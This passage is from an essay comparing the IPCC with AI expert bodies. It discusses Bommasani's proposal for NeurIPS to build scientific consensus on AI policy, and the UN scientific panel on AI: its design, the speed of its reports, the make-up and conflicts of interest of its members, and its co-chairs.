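The most detailed proposal is about how experts reach agreement. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) wants NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, to take on part of the IPCC's role. He thinks that researchers already produce plenty of evidence and that the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led with 96 experts, reviews it well. But he knows of no institution that helps AI researchers work out what they agree on.

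Bommasani would copy several of the IPCC's practices. The panel draws on a wide range of experts, uses standard terms for uncertainty instead of forcing everyone to agree, and gives governments relevant findings without telling them what to do. NeurIPS could start with a permanent working group, or with debates and surveys at the conference. Bommasani suggests two narrow topics: which tests of AI models to trust, and how regulators should decide which models to cover.

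Bommasani accepts that the search for agreement can lead the IPCC to play down extreme possibilities. That would be a bigger problem for AI, because AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. He answers people who think agreement is impossible by saying that climate scientists also "vehemently disagreed" before they built a consensus. But they disagreed mostly about policy and when the warming would become visible, and much less about climate sensitivity. Bommasani himself says that some AI experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others expect it to be a very important but normal technology.

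His narrow topics are therefore more promising than a general statement about the future of AI. NeurIPS would also have to deal with its dependence on the AI industry for much of its funding. Bommasani thinks it could manage this with conflict-of-interest rules like the ones it already uses for peer review.

### The UN's AI panel

The General Assembly's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest thing AI has to the IPCC, but it works quite differently. The table draws on the UN's *FAQ* and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

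| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments | 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity |
| Main reports | Every six to seven years | Every year |
| Approval | Governments approve the summaries line by line | The UN does not review or approve the findings |

The AI panel is in some ways closer to the 1985 Villach conference, whose participants also spoke for themselves. Governments' positions have partly reversed since the 1980s, when the United States wanted governments to control climate assessments. In negotiations over the AI panel, developing countries wanted a larger role for governments, while richer countries fiercely opposed any government influence over it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

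The design allows the panel to work quickly. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment, and in September it published a brief about the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned in its report that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Verner Suomi gave a similar warning about carbon dioxide in 1979.

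But governments may find the AI panel easier to ignore than the IPCC. Jean Ripert thought the IPCC's great advantage was that it could win officials over by involving them in its work, and the AI panel has less opportunity to do this. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, also voted against appointing the panel.

### Whom did the panel recruit?

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 places. The UN wanted outstanding expertise, a mix of disciplines and a balance of regions and genders. With about 65 applicants for each place, most members must have been replaceable.

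About two-thirds of the members work mainly at universities, according to their biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*. Five have posts at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Members must disclose their interests, but people still argue about the panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported links between the panel and donors who had helped to finance OpenAI and Anthropic.

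Few of the members seem to have made their names by preparing for advanced AI. Their fields include language processing, medical imaging, children's rights online and radiation in space. Only two of the 40 biographies, those of Qinghua Lu of Australia's national science agency and Maximilian Nickel of Meta, mention work on AI safety or on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. The biographies are only a few sentences long, so they leave out some relevant work, including Bengio's.

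The members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio's path resembles Bolin's, since he was a famous researcher who founded an institute and ran a large international assessment before he got the post. Ressa's standing comes from her journalism, which won her the Nobel Peace Prize, rather than from AI research.

The chair of the European Union's panel, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, fits the precedent better. He helped write a report on malicious uses of AI in 2018, several years before most governments paid much attention to the subject, and the panel's members later nominated him as chair. He had prepared early and was in place when officials wanted advice, though his wait was much shorter than Bolin's.
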